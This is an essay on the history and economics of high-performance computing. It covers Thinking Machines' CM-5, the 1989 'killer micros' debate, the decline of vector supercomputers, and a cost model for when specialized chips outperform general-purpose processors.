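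The CM-2's best results fit this pattern. It ran the fastest programs entered for an annual parallel computing prize in 1989 and 1990. According to Bell, these programs used 32-bit numbers and solved problems 4 to 16 times larger than scientists ordinarily would have. Bell had a stake in the question, because he had bet Hillis that traditional supercomputers would still supply more computing than massively parallel ones in 1995. But Hillis had already come to largely agree with him about SIMD.

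### The CM-5

Each node of the CM-5 contained a SPARC microprocessor, the type Sun used in its workstations. Each node ran its own copy of the program, so it could follow a different branch from the others if its data required it. The nodes waited for each other only when the program required it. Engineers replaced the hypercube with a tree-shaped data network and added separate networks for coordinating the nodes and finding faults. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (1992) describes the aim as a design that could grow to any size a customer could afford.

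Thinking Machines switched to commodity chips mainly because commercial microprocessors were improving faster than custom ones, according to the online history *connection machine*. Bell put the improvement in commercial microprocessors at 60% per year, which quadruples performance in three years. Thinking Machines could not keep up with that pace, and had made the CM-2's processor chip with the same two-micron technology as the CM-1's.

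DARPA also wanted more speed. A new federal program aimed to produce a computer that could do a trillion floating-point operations per second, or one teraflop, and DARPA gave Thinking Machines an initial $12 million to build a smaller version by 1992. Several rivals were already building parallel machines from microprocessors, which let them use more existing software, but according to Taubes, Thinking Machines argued internally for 18 months before it agreed to do the same.

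The CM-5 combined commodity SPARC chips with custom vector units, which provided most of its arithmetic speed. Each SPARC chip had four of these units, with a combined peak of 128 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second). Bell calculated that memory often could not supply data to the units fast enough. Adding two lists takes three memory accesses per addition, two to read and one to write. The four units together could make 64 million accesses per second, enough for 21 million additions, a sixth of the peak. Cray's C90 could reach half its peak on the same task.

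Communication between nodes was another bottleneck. A node had to do about 100 operations for each number it sent, or it would spend time waiting. Large problems with few messages could meet this condition, but many ordinary supercomputer programs could not. *Communication and computation performance of the CM-5* reports that applications reached roughly 40% of the theoretical processing rate.

The CM-5 was still extremely fast on favorable problems. In June 1993 a 1,024-node model led the first TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers, at 59.7 gigaflops. The list ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a task Bell considered the best case for a highly parallel machine.

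### Why commodity processors did not save the company

Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992, the CM-5's first full year on the market. It filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994, fourteen months after the CM-5 topped the TOP500 list. The 1994 date comes from Taubes, who wrote within about a year of the filing, but Gilliam and one of the Computer History Museum's pages give 1993.

With commodity processors, Thinking Machines could benefit from other companies' spending on chip design, but so could its competitors. Intel was building parallel computers from its own i860 microprocessors. Cray planned to use DEC's Alpha, Convex was working with Hewlett-Packard's chips, and IBM had designs based on its own workstations. Bell's price comparison shows how little of an advantage this left:

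| Type of computer, 1992 | Peak operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|
| Traditional vector supercomputer | 500–1,000 |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 | 4,300 |
| Leading workstations | 5,000 |
| Intel Paragon, largest planned version | 6,000 |

These are peak speeds, which make the parallel machines look better than they were in practice. Still, they explain why the CM-5 looked attractive compared with a Cray but not with the machines most like it. Thinking Machines still had to pay for its own vector units, networks and software. By Gilliam's count, it sold only 125 computers in its history, so each sale had to cover a large share of these fixed costs.

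The company now depended on its suppliers' schedules too. The processors it had chosen for the CM-5 were not ready in time, so it shipped some machines with older, slower ones. Tech Monitor reported at the launch that the vector units would arrive early the following year, as an upgrade for the first buyers. Taubes writes that the CM-5 was at first slower than the CM-2. A customer who waited could expect a better machine at a lower price, and Bell publicly advised the government to wait. He predicted that a one-teraflop computer would cost about $40 million in 1995. At the time of his prediction, a CM-5 with that promised speed was priced in the hundreds of millions.

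DARPA had protected the company from this kind of competition. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the agency had subsidized the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the full price. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue up to then. The George H. W. Bush administration, embarrassed by the story, ended the special treatment just as the CM-5 came out.

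That fifth understates the company's dependence on DARPA, which also bought machines for its contractors, paid for research and found other buyers. Only about a tenth of the 125 machines went to commercial customers. DARPA had more than $100 million for high-performance computing systems in 1992, but Thinking Machines now had to compete for it. That budget supports Taubes, who rejects the common explanation that the company failed because science funding was cut after the Cold War.

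Software made it harder to find other customers. The company tried to protect existing users by letting the CM-2 run CM-1 programs and by offering the same parallel versions of Fortran and C on the CM-5. But its programmers still had to write new system software for each design. New customers usually had to rewrite their programs and often find new algorithms, and Bell thought that organizations concerned with cost could not afford the effort unless it gave them some unique advantage. Programs for a Cray already existed, and scientists knew how to write more.

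Taubes puts most of the blame on management, especially Handler. In 1989 she signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, or $37 per square foot, while the software company Lotus paid $8 across the street. She also turned down mergers when the company was doing well. Thinking Machines sold two machines to American Express but did not set up a group to serve businesses, which wanted to search their customer records for patterns. Hillis complained that "the real money is in handling Wal-Mart's inventory," not in searching for the origins of the universe.

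Some of this comes from people who had lost arguments inside the company. Taubes presents Howard Resnikoff, its research director, as an early advocate of a more general machine, but the MIT students list him among those who wanted to stay with AI after the CM-1. The company did waste money, but not enough to explain its failure. If it had paid rent at Lotus's rate, it would have spent about $1.3 million a year on rent and still lost over $12 million in 1992.

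Management mattered more to whether anyone would rescue the company. Sun and IBM both showed interest near the end, but according to Lew Tucker, one of Thinking Machines' research directors, they didn't want its debts, which included $36 million in future rent. A merger in 1990 might well have preserved the technology inside a larger firm. As an independent company, Thinking Machines would still have had to sell a few dozen expensive computers a year against rivals that had similar processors and other sources of income.

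### The programming style that survived

Thinking Machines came out of bankruptcy as a small software company. It sold programs for its former competitors' parallel computers, including Darwin, a package for finding patterns in business data.

The Connection Machine's method of programming, called data-parallel programming, outlasted its hardware. The programmer writes one sequence of operations and applies each to a whole collection of data, and the compiler decides how to divide the data among the processors. Thinking Machines worked with the committee revising Fortran and made the new array operations run in parallel. It also added a FORALL statement, which lets the compiler carry out an assignment for all elements of an array in any order. FORALL later became part of standard Fortran.

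Data-parallel programming did not require SIMD hardware. Bell found that by 1992 nearly all parallel computers used a looser version of the method, in which every processor runs the same program on its own share of the data at its own pace. A Fortran program in this style could run on a Cray, a CM-5 or a network of workstations, so a Thinking Machines customer who had rewritten a program for parallel hardware could take it to another manufacturer. Graphics processors later brought data-parallel programming to far more users than the Connection Machine had.

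## How did microprocessors displace vector supercomputers?

Thinking Machines built the CM-5 to win customers from the makers of vector supercomputers, whose business was much healthier. *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) counts 187 vector supercomputers installed worldwide in 1986 and 530 in 1992. Cray Research had made about 60% of them. Car makers and oil companies had joined the government laboratories as customers, partly because software companies now sold programs that ran on a Cray.

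Vector supercomputers began to lose their market while they could still run some programs 100 times as fast as a workstation, unlike Lisp machines, which lost theirs after ordinary workstations had nearly caught up with them.

### How a Cray reached its speed

The Cray-1's processor had eight vector registers, each holding up to 64 numbers. One instruction could fill a register from memory, another could add the numbers in two registers, and a third could write the results back to memory.

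The arithmetic circuits worked like an assembly line, a method called pipelining. A floating-point addition took six steps, each lasting one clock cycle of 12.5 nanoseconds. As soon as one pair of numbers moved to the second step, the next pair entered the first. The first sum came out after six cycles and the rest followed at one per cycle, so 64 additions took about 69 cycles instead of 384. The processor could also send each product from the multiplier straight into the adder, which let it finish two operations per cycle, or 160 million per second.

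Pipelines are only useful if memory supplies numbers fast enough. The Cray-1's memory chips needed four cycles to deliver a word and get ready for the next request, so its designer, Seymour Cray, split the memory into 16 banks and put consecutive words in consecutive banks. Other banks could deliver words while one recovered, which let the memory supply a word every cycle. A program that read only every sixteenth word would use the same bank each time and get its data at a quarter of the speed. In the X-MP of 1982, each processor could make three memory transfers at once, enough to read two numbers and write a third.

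The Cray-1's main competitor, Control Data's Cyber 205, had no vector registers. It streamed numbers from memory through the arithmetic circuits and back. Each stream took a long time to start, so the machine was fast only on long rows of numbers. Control Data sold about 30, while Cray Research sold 65 Cray-1s.

The Cray-1 was also the fastest scalar computer of its time. This mattered a great deal even for programs that were mostly vector code because, by Amdahl's law, the remaining scalar code limits the overall speedup. A laboratory could run all its programs on its Cray, since no other machine would have run any of them faster.

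### Why it cost so much

Cray used a type of bipolar circuit called emitter-coupled logic, or ECL. ECL is fast because its transistors never switch fully on, a state that takes time to leave. But the circuits constantly draw current and give off heat. Only a few fit on a chip, so a processor needed thousands of chips, connected by short wires and cooled by liquid. Microprocessors used CMOS circuits, which were slower but drew little current except when they switched, so a whole processor could fit on one chip. Microprocessor Report, an industry newsletter, estimated in 1995 that a four-processor Cray Y-MP would take up most of a living room and use about $10,000 of electricity a month.

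The memory was expensive too. Every bank needed its own connections to the processors, and they all had to keep up with the clock. Hamrick (1990) argued in *Killer Micros and vectorized code* that even in smaller shared machines, the memory system determined most of the cost and performance, while the processors made up a very small part of the cost. Hamrick worked for Convex, which sold scaled-down vector computers.

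Supercomputer makers also had to recover their design costs from few sales. Bell's December 1989 article *Technical Computing Alternatives* says that a new supercomputer took at least three years to develop, and more likely five to seven. It also cites estimates by the research firm Dataquest that put 1989 shipments at about 130 supercomputers and 290,000 workstations. Those 130 supercomputers came from several companies, and ADMIN Magazine points out that each company designed its own vector processor and could spread the cost only over its own systems.

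### The killer micros debate

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks, a computational physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, posted a message to comp.arch, an online discussion group about computer architecture. He wrote that the best microprocessors now ran scalar code faster than supercomputers, and that custom processors were doomed in that market. Engineers and scientists argued about this for the next ten days in the thread *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989).

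Few of them disputed the point about scalar code. Brooks had a mostly scalar program that ran faster on Intel's 40 MHz i860 microprocessor than on a Cray X-MP, even though the i860's compiler was new and the Cray's was mature. John McCalpin, a researcher at Florida State University, replied that this had been fairly obvious for a few years, but that people bought supercomputers for other work.

Brooks estimated that a computer with one of the new microprocessors had a cost advantage of about 70 times for scalar code and 3 to 7 times for highly vectorized code. A machine that matched a Cray on his own programs cost about $60,000, compared with roughly $3 million for each processor of a Y-MP. Low-priority time on a Y-MP cost $250 an hour, while a $40,000 microprocessor system thrown away after a year would cost about $5 an hour.

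Hugh LaMaster of NASA's Ames Research Center, who had heard such predictions for 15 years, did his own calculation. He found that microprocessor systems and supercomputers now cost about the same per floating-point operation delivered, which he called a big change from his last calculation some months earlier. Brooks had claimed a larger advantage for microprocessors, but LaMaster thought Brooks might be looking at the faster chips about to arrive.

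Both estimates assume that the computers are busy. A workstation that sits idle 90% of the time costs ten times as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. Hamrick wrote the next spring that Brooks had mentioned low use of some 300 workstations. Brooks's answer was to put many microprocessors in one shared machine, as he did with his own.

#### A hundred times faster

McCalpin had several programs that ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer from a Control Data subsidiary, as on a workstation with a 25 MHz MIPS R3000 microprocessor. They needed hundreds of hours on the ETA, and every 100 hours of that work would have taken more than a year on the workstation.

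But he also worked out when a slower machine would be the better choice. The ETA was only 20 times as fast as the Ardent Titan, a new workstation with vector hardware. A Titan running all day could do as much as the ETA did in 1.2 hours, so a scientist who got less than that each day on the ETA would finish sooner with a Titan. Anyone who got less than about 14 minutes a day would finish sooner even with the plain MIPS workstation. George Seibel, of the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out that people rarely got a Cray processor to themselves. He thought the number that mattered for most users was speed per dollar.

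Figures from Bell, who was a vice president of the company that sold the Titan, support this. A later Titan with two processors cost about a twentieth as much as a Cray Y-MP with one. It had about half the Cray's throughput on a typical mix of scientific programs and a sixth of its speed on a small set of linear equations, which suits vector hardware better. The Titan therefore delivered about ten times as much performance for the money on the mix and three times as much on the equations.

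#### Would microprocessors take vector code too?

Brooks thought microprocessors would displace vector supercomputers within five years. The newest microprocessors already had pipelined floating-point arithmetic and could handle several memory requests at once, and memory makers could easily put several banks on one chip. He wrote that taking over the supercomputer market required no new technology, only a decision to do it.

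McCalpin doubted that chip makers would have a reason to do this. Adding two rows of 64-bit numbers at full speed takes three 8-byte memory transfers, or 24 bytes, per clock cycle. With the ETA-10G's clock of about 7 nanoseconds, that comes to 3.4 billion bytes per second for a single pipeline. An ordinary program on a microprocessor could not use nearly that much bandwidth, and a company that sold chips by the million would save money by leaving the extra out.

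Robert Colwell, an engineer at the computer maker Multiflow, agreed that this was where the money went. Supercomputer designers, he argued, had balanced their machines for a particular set of programs rather than trying to build the fastest scalar machine, so nobody could call the designs obsolete without specifying the programs. To compete for that work, workstation makers would have to pay for the same memory and input/output systems, or else "convince the users that they can live without all that performance."

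Eric Raymond, a programmer, argued that "speed goes where the volume market is" because sales volume pays for getting the most out of each generation of chips. He cited Lisp machines as a case where this had already happened. He predicted that supercomputer companies would keep spending on exotic materials and research fads until commodity chips outperformed their machines on real work.

#### Many small processors

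Brooks expected future supercomputers to contain hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, with custom hardware only to connect them. McCalpin objected that programs that could not use vector hardware probably could not use many processors either.

Brooks's counterexample was a program that simulates radiation by following many random particles. Each particle has a different history, so a vector instruction wastes much of its work on particles to which it doesn't apply. Rewriting the program for vector hardware had made it at most twice as fast on an X-MP. But separate processors can easily follow separate particles. A Sequent computer with 30 microprocessors ran the program 24 times as fast as a single one did, and 2.8 times as fast as the X-MP, at a much lower price.

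This showed that some scalar programs split up well, though not how many. McCalpin thought such machines would be unable to compete with Cray for at least five years, because too few users would be able to program them. Michael Golan of Princeton saw no real future for parallel computing, because single processors were improving so fast.

#### Who coined the phrase?

Strohmaier and colleagues credit Brooks with coining "killer micros" and recall seeing it on magazine front pages at the beginning of the 1990s. Microprocessor Report credits Eugene Miya instead. The Jargon File's *killer micro* entry says only that Brooks popularized the term around 1990. The phrase appears in the subject line of McCalpin's first reply, whose archived header is dated October 14, 1989. That proves Brooks was using it by then, but he could have picked it up from someone else.

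### What happened to the supercomputer makers

Control Data had closed ETA Systems, the maker of McCalpin's ETA-10G, in April 1989, six months before the debate. ETA's largest model had a peak speed of 10 gigaflops, well above the competing Cray's, and used CMOS chips cooled with liquid nitrogen so they would run fast. Microprocessors had little to do with the company's failure, which Strohmaier and colleagues attribute largely to its neglect of standard operating systems and programming tools.

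Seymour Cray's next company fits Raymond's prediction almost exactly. Cray left Cray Research in 1989 and founded Cray Computer to build the Cray-3 from gallium arsenide, which switches faster than silicon but is much harder to make into chips. The company delivered one machine, never made a sale and went bankrupt in 1995. Steve Chen, who had designed the X-MP, also left to build a faster vector machine, with money from IBM. He ran out of funds before selling any, and by 1995 he was designing servers around Intel's Pentium Pro.

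Cray Research lasted longer by selling both kinds of machine. In 1993 it introduced the T3D, a massively parallel computer with DEC Alpha microprocessors. Cray bought the processors and designed the network itself, which was the division of labor that Brooks had described. The network passed messages between processors faster than any earlier one. The T3D's successor, the T3E, took six of the top ten places on the TOP500 list in June 1997. The company's last big ECL vector machine, the T90 series, cost too much for its speed and was not a commercial success.

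Strohmaier and colleagues distinguish two changes that people often lump together under "killer micros". One was the move from ECL to CMOS, which every maker of large computers eventually made. The other was the move from vector processors to microprocessors, which Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC did not fully accept. Fujitsu and NEC were selling CMOS vector machines by the mid-1990s. Some of Cray's trouble therefore came from staying too long with expensive ECL circuits, which a vector design did not require.

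Business customers contributed as much as scientific ones to the decline of vector supercomputers. Companies had been slow to buy massively parallel machines, which were often unreliable, and many kept their old vector computers. From 1994, SGI, Digital and Sun sold them larger versions of their workstations, which had several processors sharing one memory and were easier to adopt. IBM sold clusters of its workstation processors, which many customers used for databases. Industrial sites' share of the TOP500 machines rose from 17% in June 1995 to 48% in June 1999. Supercomputer makers that sold only to scientists and engineers now had to compete with companies that could also recover their development costs from banks and retailers. Of 14 major supercomputer companies in the early 1990s, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and IBM were still independent and in the business by 1999.

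### From ASCI Red to homemade clusters

In 1995 the US Department of Energy ordered a $46 million computer from Intel for nuclear weapons simulations. The computer, called ASCI Red, had more than 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, the same chips that Intel was about to sell for ordinary PCs. In June 1997 it became the first computer on the TOP500 to exceed one teraflop. Bell had expected a one-teraflop computer to be on sale by 1995.

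ASCI Red still needed a custom network, but clusters called Beowulfs used standard network equipment. Bell and Gray (2001), in *High Performance Computing*, trace them to a 1993 NASA project to build a one-gigaflop workstation for less than $50,000. In 1994 the project's members built a cluster from 16 Intel 486 computers for $40,000. They used free software, and anyone could copy the design. By June 2001 there were 28 Beowulfs on the TOP500 and probably several thousand elsewhere.

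Menke's *Tera Rex* describes a cluster at Los Alamos called Avalon, which cost $400,000 and ranked 160th on the TOP500 list in June 1999. It solved the list's benchmark, a set of linear equations, at 48.6 gigaflops. Four years earlier, Cray's T932, the $35 million top model of the T90 series, had a peak speed of 58 gigaflops. Linear equations suit a cluster unusually well, but on that task Avalon delivered about 70 times as much speed per dollar as the T932.

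The price difference was large enough to make up for clusters' lower efficiency. Bell and Gray estimated in 2001 that one vector processor had the peak speed of six to eight microprocessors. On real programs, shared-memory computers such as vector machines reached 30–50% of their peak speed, while clusters reached only 5–15%. These ranges imply that one vector processor did the work of 12 to 80 microprocessors. At Bell and Gray's price of about $3,000 per commodity processor, 80 would have cost $240,000, whereas each processor in a T932 had cost over $1 million in 1995.

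80 processors can replace one only if the program can use them all. Bell and Gray wrote that very few applications could use more than 100. Car crash simulation, aerodynamics and climate modeling still ran mostly on vector machines, often using old programs that nobody had managed to convert.

### Vector machines on the TOP500

The figures for 1993 and 2001 come from Bell and Gray, and the figure for 2004 comes from Tech Monitor.

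| List | Vector machines among the 500 | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 332 (66%) | In June, four CM-5s led and five of the top ten were vector machines |
| November 1998 | — | No vector machine in the top ten; the best was 18th |
| 2001 | 50 (10%) | An IBM machine with 8,192 microprocessors led |
| November 2004 | 21 (4%) | The best vector machine was third |

American vector machines disappeared first. According to TOP500 (2001), every vector system on the June 2001 list was Japanese. But American buyers had not chosen freely between vector machines and clusters. Bell and Gray count very high US tariffs on Japanese supercomputers, and policies that kept government agencies from buying them, among the reasons for the switch to clusters.

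The lists can also be used to check Brooks's five-year deadline, which passed in October 1994. That June, an Intel Paragon built from i860 microprocessors took first place, but the Numerical Wind Tunnel, a Fujitsu vector machine, led four of the seven lists from November 1993 to November 1996. Microprocessors did not take a lasting lead until ASCI Red, nearly three years after the deadline, and they lost it in 2002. The microprocessor machines led because they used many more processors, since a single vector processor was still several times as fast as a single microprocessor.

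Brooks was also too hopeful about programming. He expected large machines to have shared memory, so that programmers would not have to send data between processors. But most scientists who used clusters had to write code that explicitly passed messages between processors. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005), in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, report that most users still found the programming tools for parallel supercomputers inadequate. McCalpin had been right about this difficulty, but many users put up with it because of the savings.

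### What microprocessors absorbed and what they left out

Chipmakers built much of the Cray's processor design into commodity microprocessors. Pipelined floating-point arithmetic was standard in workstation chips by the early 1990s. Later in the decade, Intel added short vector instructions to its PC processors, mainly for sound, video and games. Each instruction worked on a few numbers packed into one register, whereas a Cray vector instruction handled up to 64 numbers. The Pentium 4 could process two 64-bit numbers with one instruction, and later Intel chips could process eight.

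The Pentium 4, which Strohmaier and colleagues date to 2001, also had a faster connection to memory. Until then Intel chips had been rare in supercomputers. The number of TOP500 systems with Intel processors rose from 6 in November 2000 to 318 in November 2004.

Brooks's prediction about memory chips also came true. The synchronous memory chips that PCs used from the late 1990s each had several banks, and they became good enough that NEC used them in its SX-5 vector machine instead of faster, more expensive memory.

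According to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), the memory bandwidth of commodity microprocessors grew by 38% a year between 1982 and 2004, but by only 23% a year after 1995. Processor speed grew much faster, so each new generation of chips could do more arithmetic for every number that arrived from memory.

McCalpin's argument about incentives explains this split quite well. PC buyers wanted better games and video, so they paid for pipelines and short vectors that scientists could also use. Most PC programs reused data already in the cache, and few PC buyers would have paid for 24 bytes of memory traffic per cycle.

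Some scientific programs can be rewritten to reuse data in the cache. Others, including many weather and ocean models, go through huge arrays and do only a little arithmetic on each number. A microprocessor running these programs spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, which is one reason clusters reached such a small fraction of their peak speed.

### The Earth Simulator and Hennessy's forecast

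In 1997 John Hennessy, the Stanford computer architect, forecast that vector machines would vanish within five to ten years. That year Hajime Miyoshi, who had helped develop Fujitsu's first supercomputers, took charge of a Japanese government project to build one of the largest vector machines ever. The machine, called the Earth Simulator, was meant to model the climate and other global processes, and NEC supplied the hardware. It was finished in February 2002, five years after Hennessy's forecast.

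The Earth Simulator entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2002 and stayed there for two and a half years. According to Strohmaier's *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*, in June 2003 it reached 35.86 teraflops with 5,120 NEC processors. The runner-up, ASCI Q at Los Alamos, reached 13.88 teraflops with 8,192 microprocessors. Each NEC processor was therefore about four times as fast as one of ASCI Q's.

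Its score on linear equations was about 90% of its peak speed of 40 teraflops. Strohmaier and colleagues write that the machine was also unusually efficient on many real applications, of which a high score is only weak evidence. American researchers were alarmed and began to argue about whether the United States had been wrong to rely on chips designed for business computers.

The Earth Simulator cost about $500 million, including its building, and some Japanese scientists resented the project because they thought it took money from other research. It showed that a vector machine could still be the fastest in the world if a government paid for it, but few other buyers could afford one. In November 2004 it accounted for more than half the combined speed of the 21 vector machines on the list. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated that commodity clusters had roughly a tenfold advantage in performance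 per dollar for programs that needed little communication between processors.

IBM's BlueGene/L took first place that month. Its processors were modest, low-power versions of chips developed for embedded devices, the small computers inside other products. IBM connected tens of thousands of them through several specialized networks, which made the machine very different from an ordinary cluster even though it used mass-market processor technology.

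Hennessy was nearly right about the market. Vector machines fell from two-thirds of the TOP500 in 1993 to 4% by the middle of the window he predicted, but they did not vanish. Cray returned to vector processors with the X1 in 2003 and updated the chip in 2005. NEC followed the Earth Simulator with the SX-8, SX-9 and SX-ACE, and the center in Yokohama replaced its original machine with an SX-9 system in 2009. In 2017 NEC announced the SX-Aurora, a vector processor with very fast memory on a card that plugs into a server, where an ordinary Intel processor ran the operating system.

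## How can a slower general-purpose chip beat a faster specialized one?

General-purpose chips were the better choice over several years because they cost less and kept improving quickly. Both advantages came largely from the number of people who bought them. A buyer who compared computers on a single day, on a single kind of program, would still often have chosen a specialized one.

### How sales paid for speed

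In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described how sales of a general-purpose technology, one useful in many industries, can fund its improvement. Thompson and Spanuth trace this cycle in computing. Early computers cost so much that only a few buyers, such as the military, could justify buying one. Those sales funded better and cheaper processors. As prices fell, companies in other industries began to buy computers, and their purchases funded the next generation, which attracted still more buyers.

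Large sales also spread the cost of design over more chips. Intel sold about 400 million processors in 2015, so an extra $1 billion of design work would have added $2.50 to the cost of each. All the makers of Lisp machines together had sold perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988. Even if one company had made them all, a $10 million processor design would have added more than $1,400 to the cost of each.

Chipmakers had several ways to spend money on making processors faster. Hennessy (2019) estimates in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* that microprocessors improved by a factor of 1.4 a year for more than 40 years, which made them about a million times as fast in total throughput. Clock rates rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz. Early processors took four to ten clock cycles per instruction, while later ones completed four or more instructions per cycle. Designers also increased the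 number of processors on a chip, called cores, from one to 32.

Workstations sold in much smaller numbers than PCs, but in large enough numbers to start the cycle. In 1989, their makers shipped more than 2,000 workstations for every supercomputer.

Spending more does not always make chips improve faster. Over roughly the decade to 2017, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%, yet its processors improved more slowly than before. Sales can pay for faster chips only while engineers know affordable ways to make them.

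### Old programs on new chips

An instruction set is the list of operations a processor recognizes, and a program prepared for one instruction set normally won't run on another. In the early 1960s, according to Hennessy and Patterson, IBM sold four incompatible lines of computers, each with its own instruction set, software and type of customer. Customers who switched lines had to replace their software too. IBM ended this in 1964 with System/360, a family of computers that all ran the same programs.

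Intel likewise kept its PC processors compatible from one generation to the next. A customer could buy a new computer and immediately run the same programs faster, without paying a programmer to adapt them. Compatibility took a lot of work at both Intel and Microsoft, because programs often depended on undocumented details of the older products. But it let software companies sell a program for many years, and every program they wrote gave people another reason to buy the chips.

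Makers of specialized computers had less software to offer and often had to rewrite it, as Thinking Machines did for each new design.

They also took a long time to bring out new hardware. Gordon Bell estimated three to seven years for a supercomputer. Suppose a small company starts building a machine ten times as fast as the best microprocessor on sale, and microprocessors improve by 52% a year. If the project takes three years, the machine will be only 2.8 times as fast as the microprocessors then on sale. If it takes five years, the machine will be 1.2 times as fast, and if it takes six, it will be slower than they are when it comes out.

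### How long does a lead last?

Let *k* be the speed of the specialized product divided by the speed of the general one, and let *g* be the general product's yearly improvement. After *t* years the general product is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as fast as it was at the start. It catches up when this equals *k*, so

years until it catches up = ln(*k*) / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula makes large leads less durable than they look. A lead of 100 times lasts only twice as long as a lead of 10 times, because each year of improvement multiplies the speed of the general product instead of adding a fixed amount.

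| Lead at the start | General product improves 52% a year | 22% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 9 years |
| 10 times | 5.5 years | 11.6 years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 11 years | 23 years | 60 years |

The first two rates are Hennessy and Patterson's measurements on SPECint, a standard set of test programs that do little floating-point arithmetic. Performance on these programs rose by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year afterward. Growth slowed when Dennard scaling broke down and engineers could no longer raise clock rates without overheating the chip. The 8% rate is an official estimate of the improvement in performance per dollar from 2008 to 2013 and is probably much too low.

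Eugene Brooks used the same reasoning in the 1989 debate about killer micros that McCalpin joined. He agreed that using two processors was not worth severe software problems, because next year's microprocessor would be twice as fast. But massively parallel computers offered gains of 100 or 1,000 times. If microprocessors doubled in speed every year, a twofold gain would last one year and a hundredfold gain nearly seven.

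The formula assumes the specialized product stays the same. If its maker improves it by a fraction *h* each year, the denominator becomes ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*)). With *g* at 52% and *h* at 20%, a tenfold lead lasts 9.7 years instead of 5.5. If both improve at the same rate, the lead never ends. A company with few customers can therefore stay ahead only if it can afford new designs about as often as its much larger competitors.

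Participants in the debate thought supercomputer makers were falling behind. Hugh LaMaster of NASA pointed out how long Cray had taken to cut a few nanoseconds from its clock cycle, while systems with much faster microprocessors were less than a year away. Chris Moriondo wrote that the speed of single supercomputer processors seemed to have flattened out, so makers were adding more processors instead. These were impressions rather than measurements, but they came from people on different sides of the argument.

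### How many chips make specialization worthwhile?

A specialized chip can stay faster for years and still be a bad purchase if it costs too much, so Thompson and Spanuth built a model that includes price. In the model, a buyer spends a fixed sum on either one specialized chip or a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip is the better purchase if it does more work over the years that the sum covers.

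| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *P*ₛ / *P*ᵤ | Speed of the specialized chip divided by the speed of the first general chip | Varies |
| λ | Yearly improvement of general chips, in performance per dollar | 48% for 2000–04; 8% for 2008–13 |
| *m* | Years a buyer keeps each general chip | 4 |
| κ | Cost of making one more chip of either kind | $50 |
| *F* | Fixed cost of the specialized chip | $30 million |
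| *N* | Number of specialized chips produced | Varies |
| *T* | Years of general chips that the price of one specialized chip would buy | Calculated |

Start with the cost. Going by Intel's accounts, Thompson and Spanuth assume that each general chip's share of fixed cost equals the cost of making it, so a general chip costs 2κ, or $100. A specialized chip costs κ plus its own share of fixed cost, *F*/*N*. They also assume that sellers add the same percentage markup to both, so the markup cancels. If the specialized chip costs 2.5 times as much as a general one, and buyers replace general chips every four years, the same money pays for ten years of general chips. In symbols,

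*T* = *m* × (κ + *F*/*N*) / 2κ = (*m*/2) × (1 + *F*/(κ*N*))

Next comes the amount of work. The specialized chip runs at the same speed throughout, so it does *P*ₛ × *T*. The general chips start at speed *P*ᵤ and improve by λ each year. Adding up their speed from the start to year *T* gives

*P*ᵤ × ((1 + λ)^*T* − 1) / ln(1 + λ)

The two amounts are equal when

*P*ₛ / *P*ᵤ = ((1 + λ)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + λ))

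The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over *T* years, as a multiple of their starting speed. The specialized chip is worth buying only if it beats that average.

#### A chip that is ten times as fast

At λ = 48%, a series of general chips takes about 9.2 years to average ten times its starting speed. A specialized chip with a tenfold advantage is therefore worth buying only if it costs no more than 9.2 years of general chips, which is $230. Each specialized chip costs $50 to make, leaving $180 toward the fixed cost. Covering the $30 million fixed cost therefore requires selling about 167,000 chips.

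At λ = 8%, general chips take about 47 years to reach the same average. The specialized chip can therefore cost about $1,160, so the maker can recover the $30 million from 27,000 chips. The volumes below are Thompson and Spanuth's, and the years follow from their equation.

| Speed-up from specialization | Chips needed at λ = 48% | *T* | Chips needed at λ = 8% | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 16 years |
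| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 47 years |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 17 years | 15,000 | 84 years |

The equation also gives the speed-up a specialized chip needs for a given number of chips. With 150,000 chips, each costs $250, including $200 of fixed cost, so *T* is ten years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, they become 50 times as good in that time, and the specialized chip must start 12.6 times as fast to match their average over the period. If they improve by 8% a year, they become only about twice as good, and a speed-up of 1.5 is enough.

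A general-purpose chip can overtake a faster specialized one even when both have access to the same manufacturing technology. In the published version of their paper, Thompson and Spanuth assume that the maker of any new chip, general or specialized, can use the best technology available at the time. General-purpose chips gain because specialized chips are more expensive, so buyers must keep them longer to get their money's worth and miss several rounds of improvement.

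### How far can the numbers be trusted?

The two values of λ come from the US government's price index for microprocessors, which estimates how fast the price of a given quality of chip falls. When that price falls by 48%, $52 buys what $100 did before, so performance per dollar rises by 92%. With 92% as the rate in the equation, a run of 150,000 specialized chips would have needed a speed-up of about 106 times in 2000–04 instead of 12.6, which further helps explain why specialized chips had trouble finding a market.

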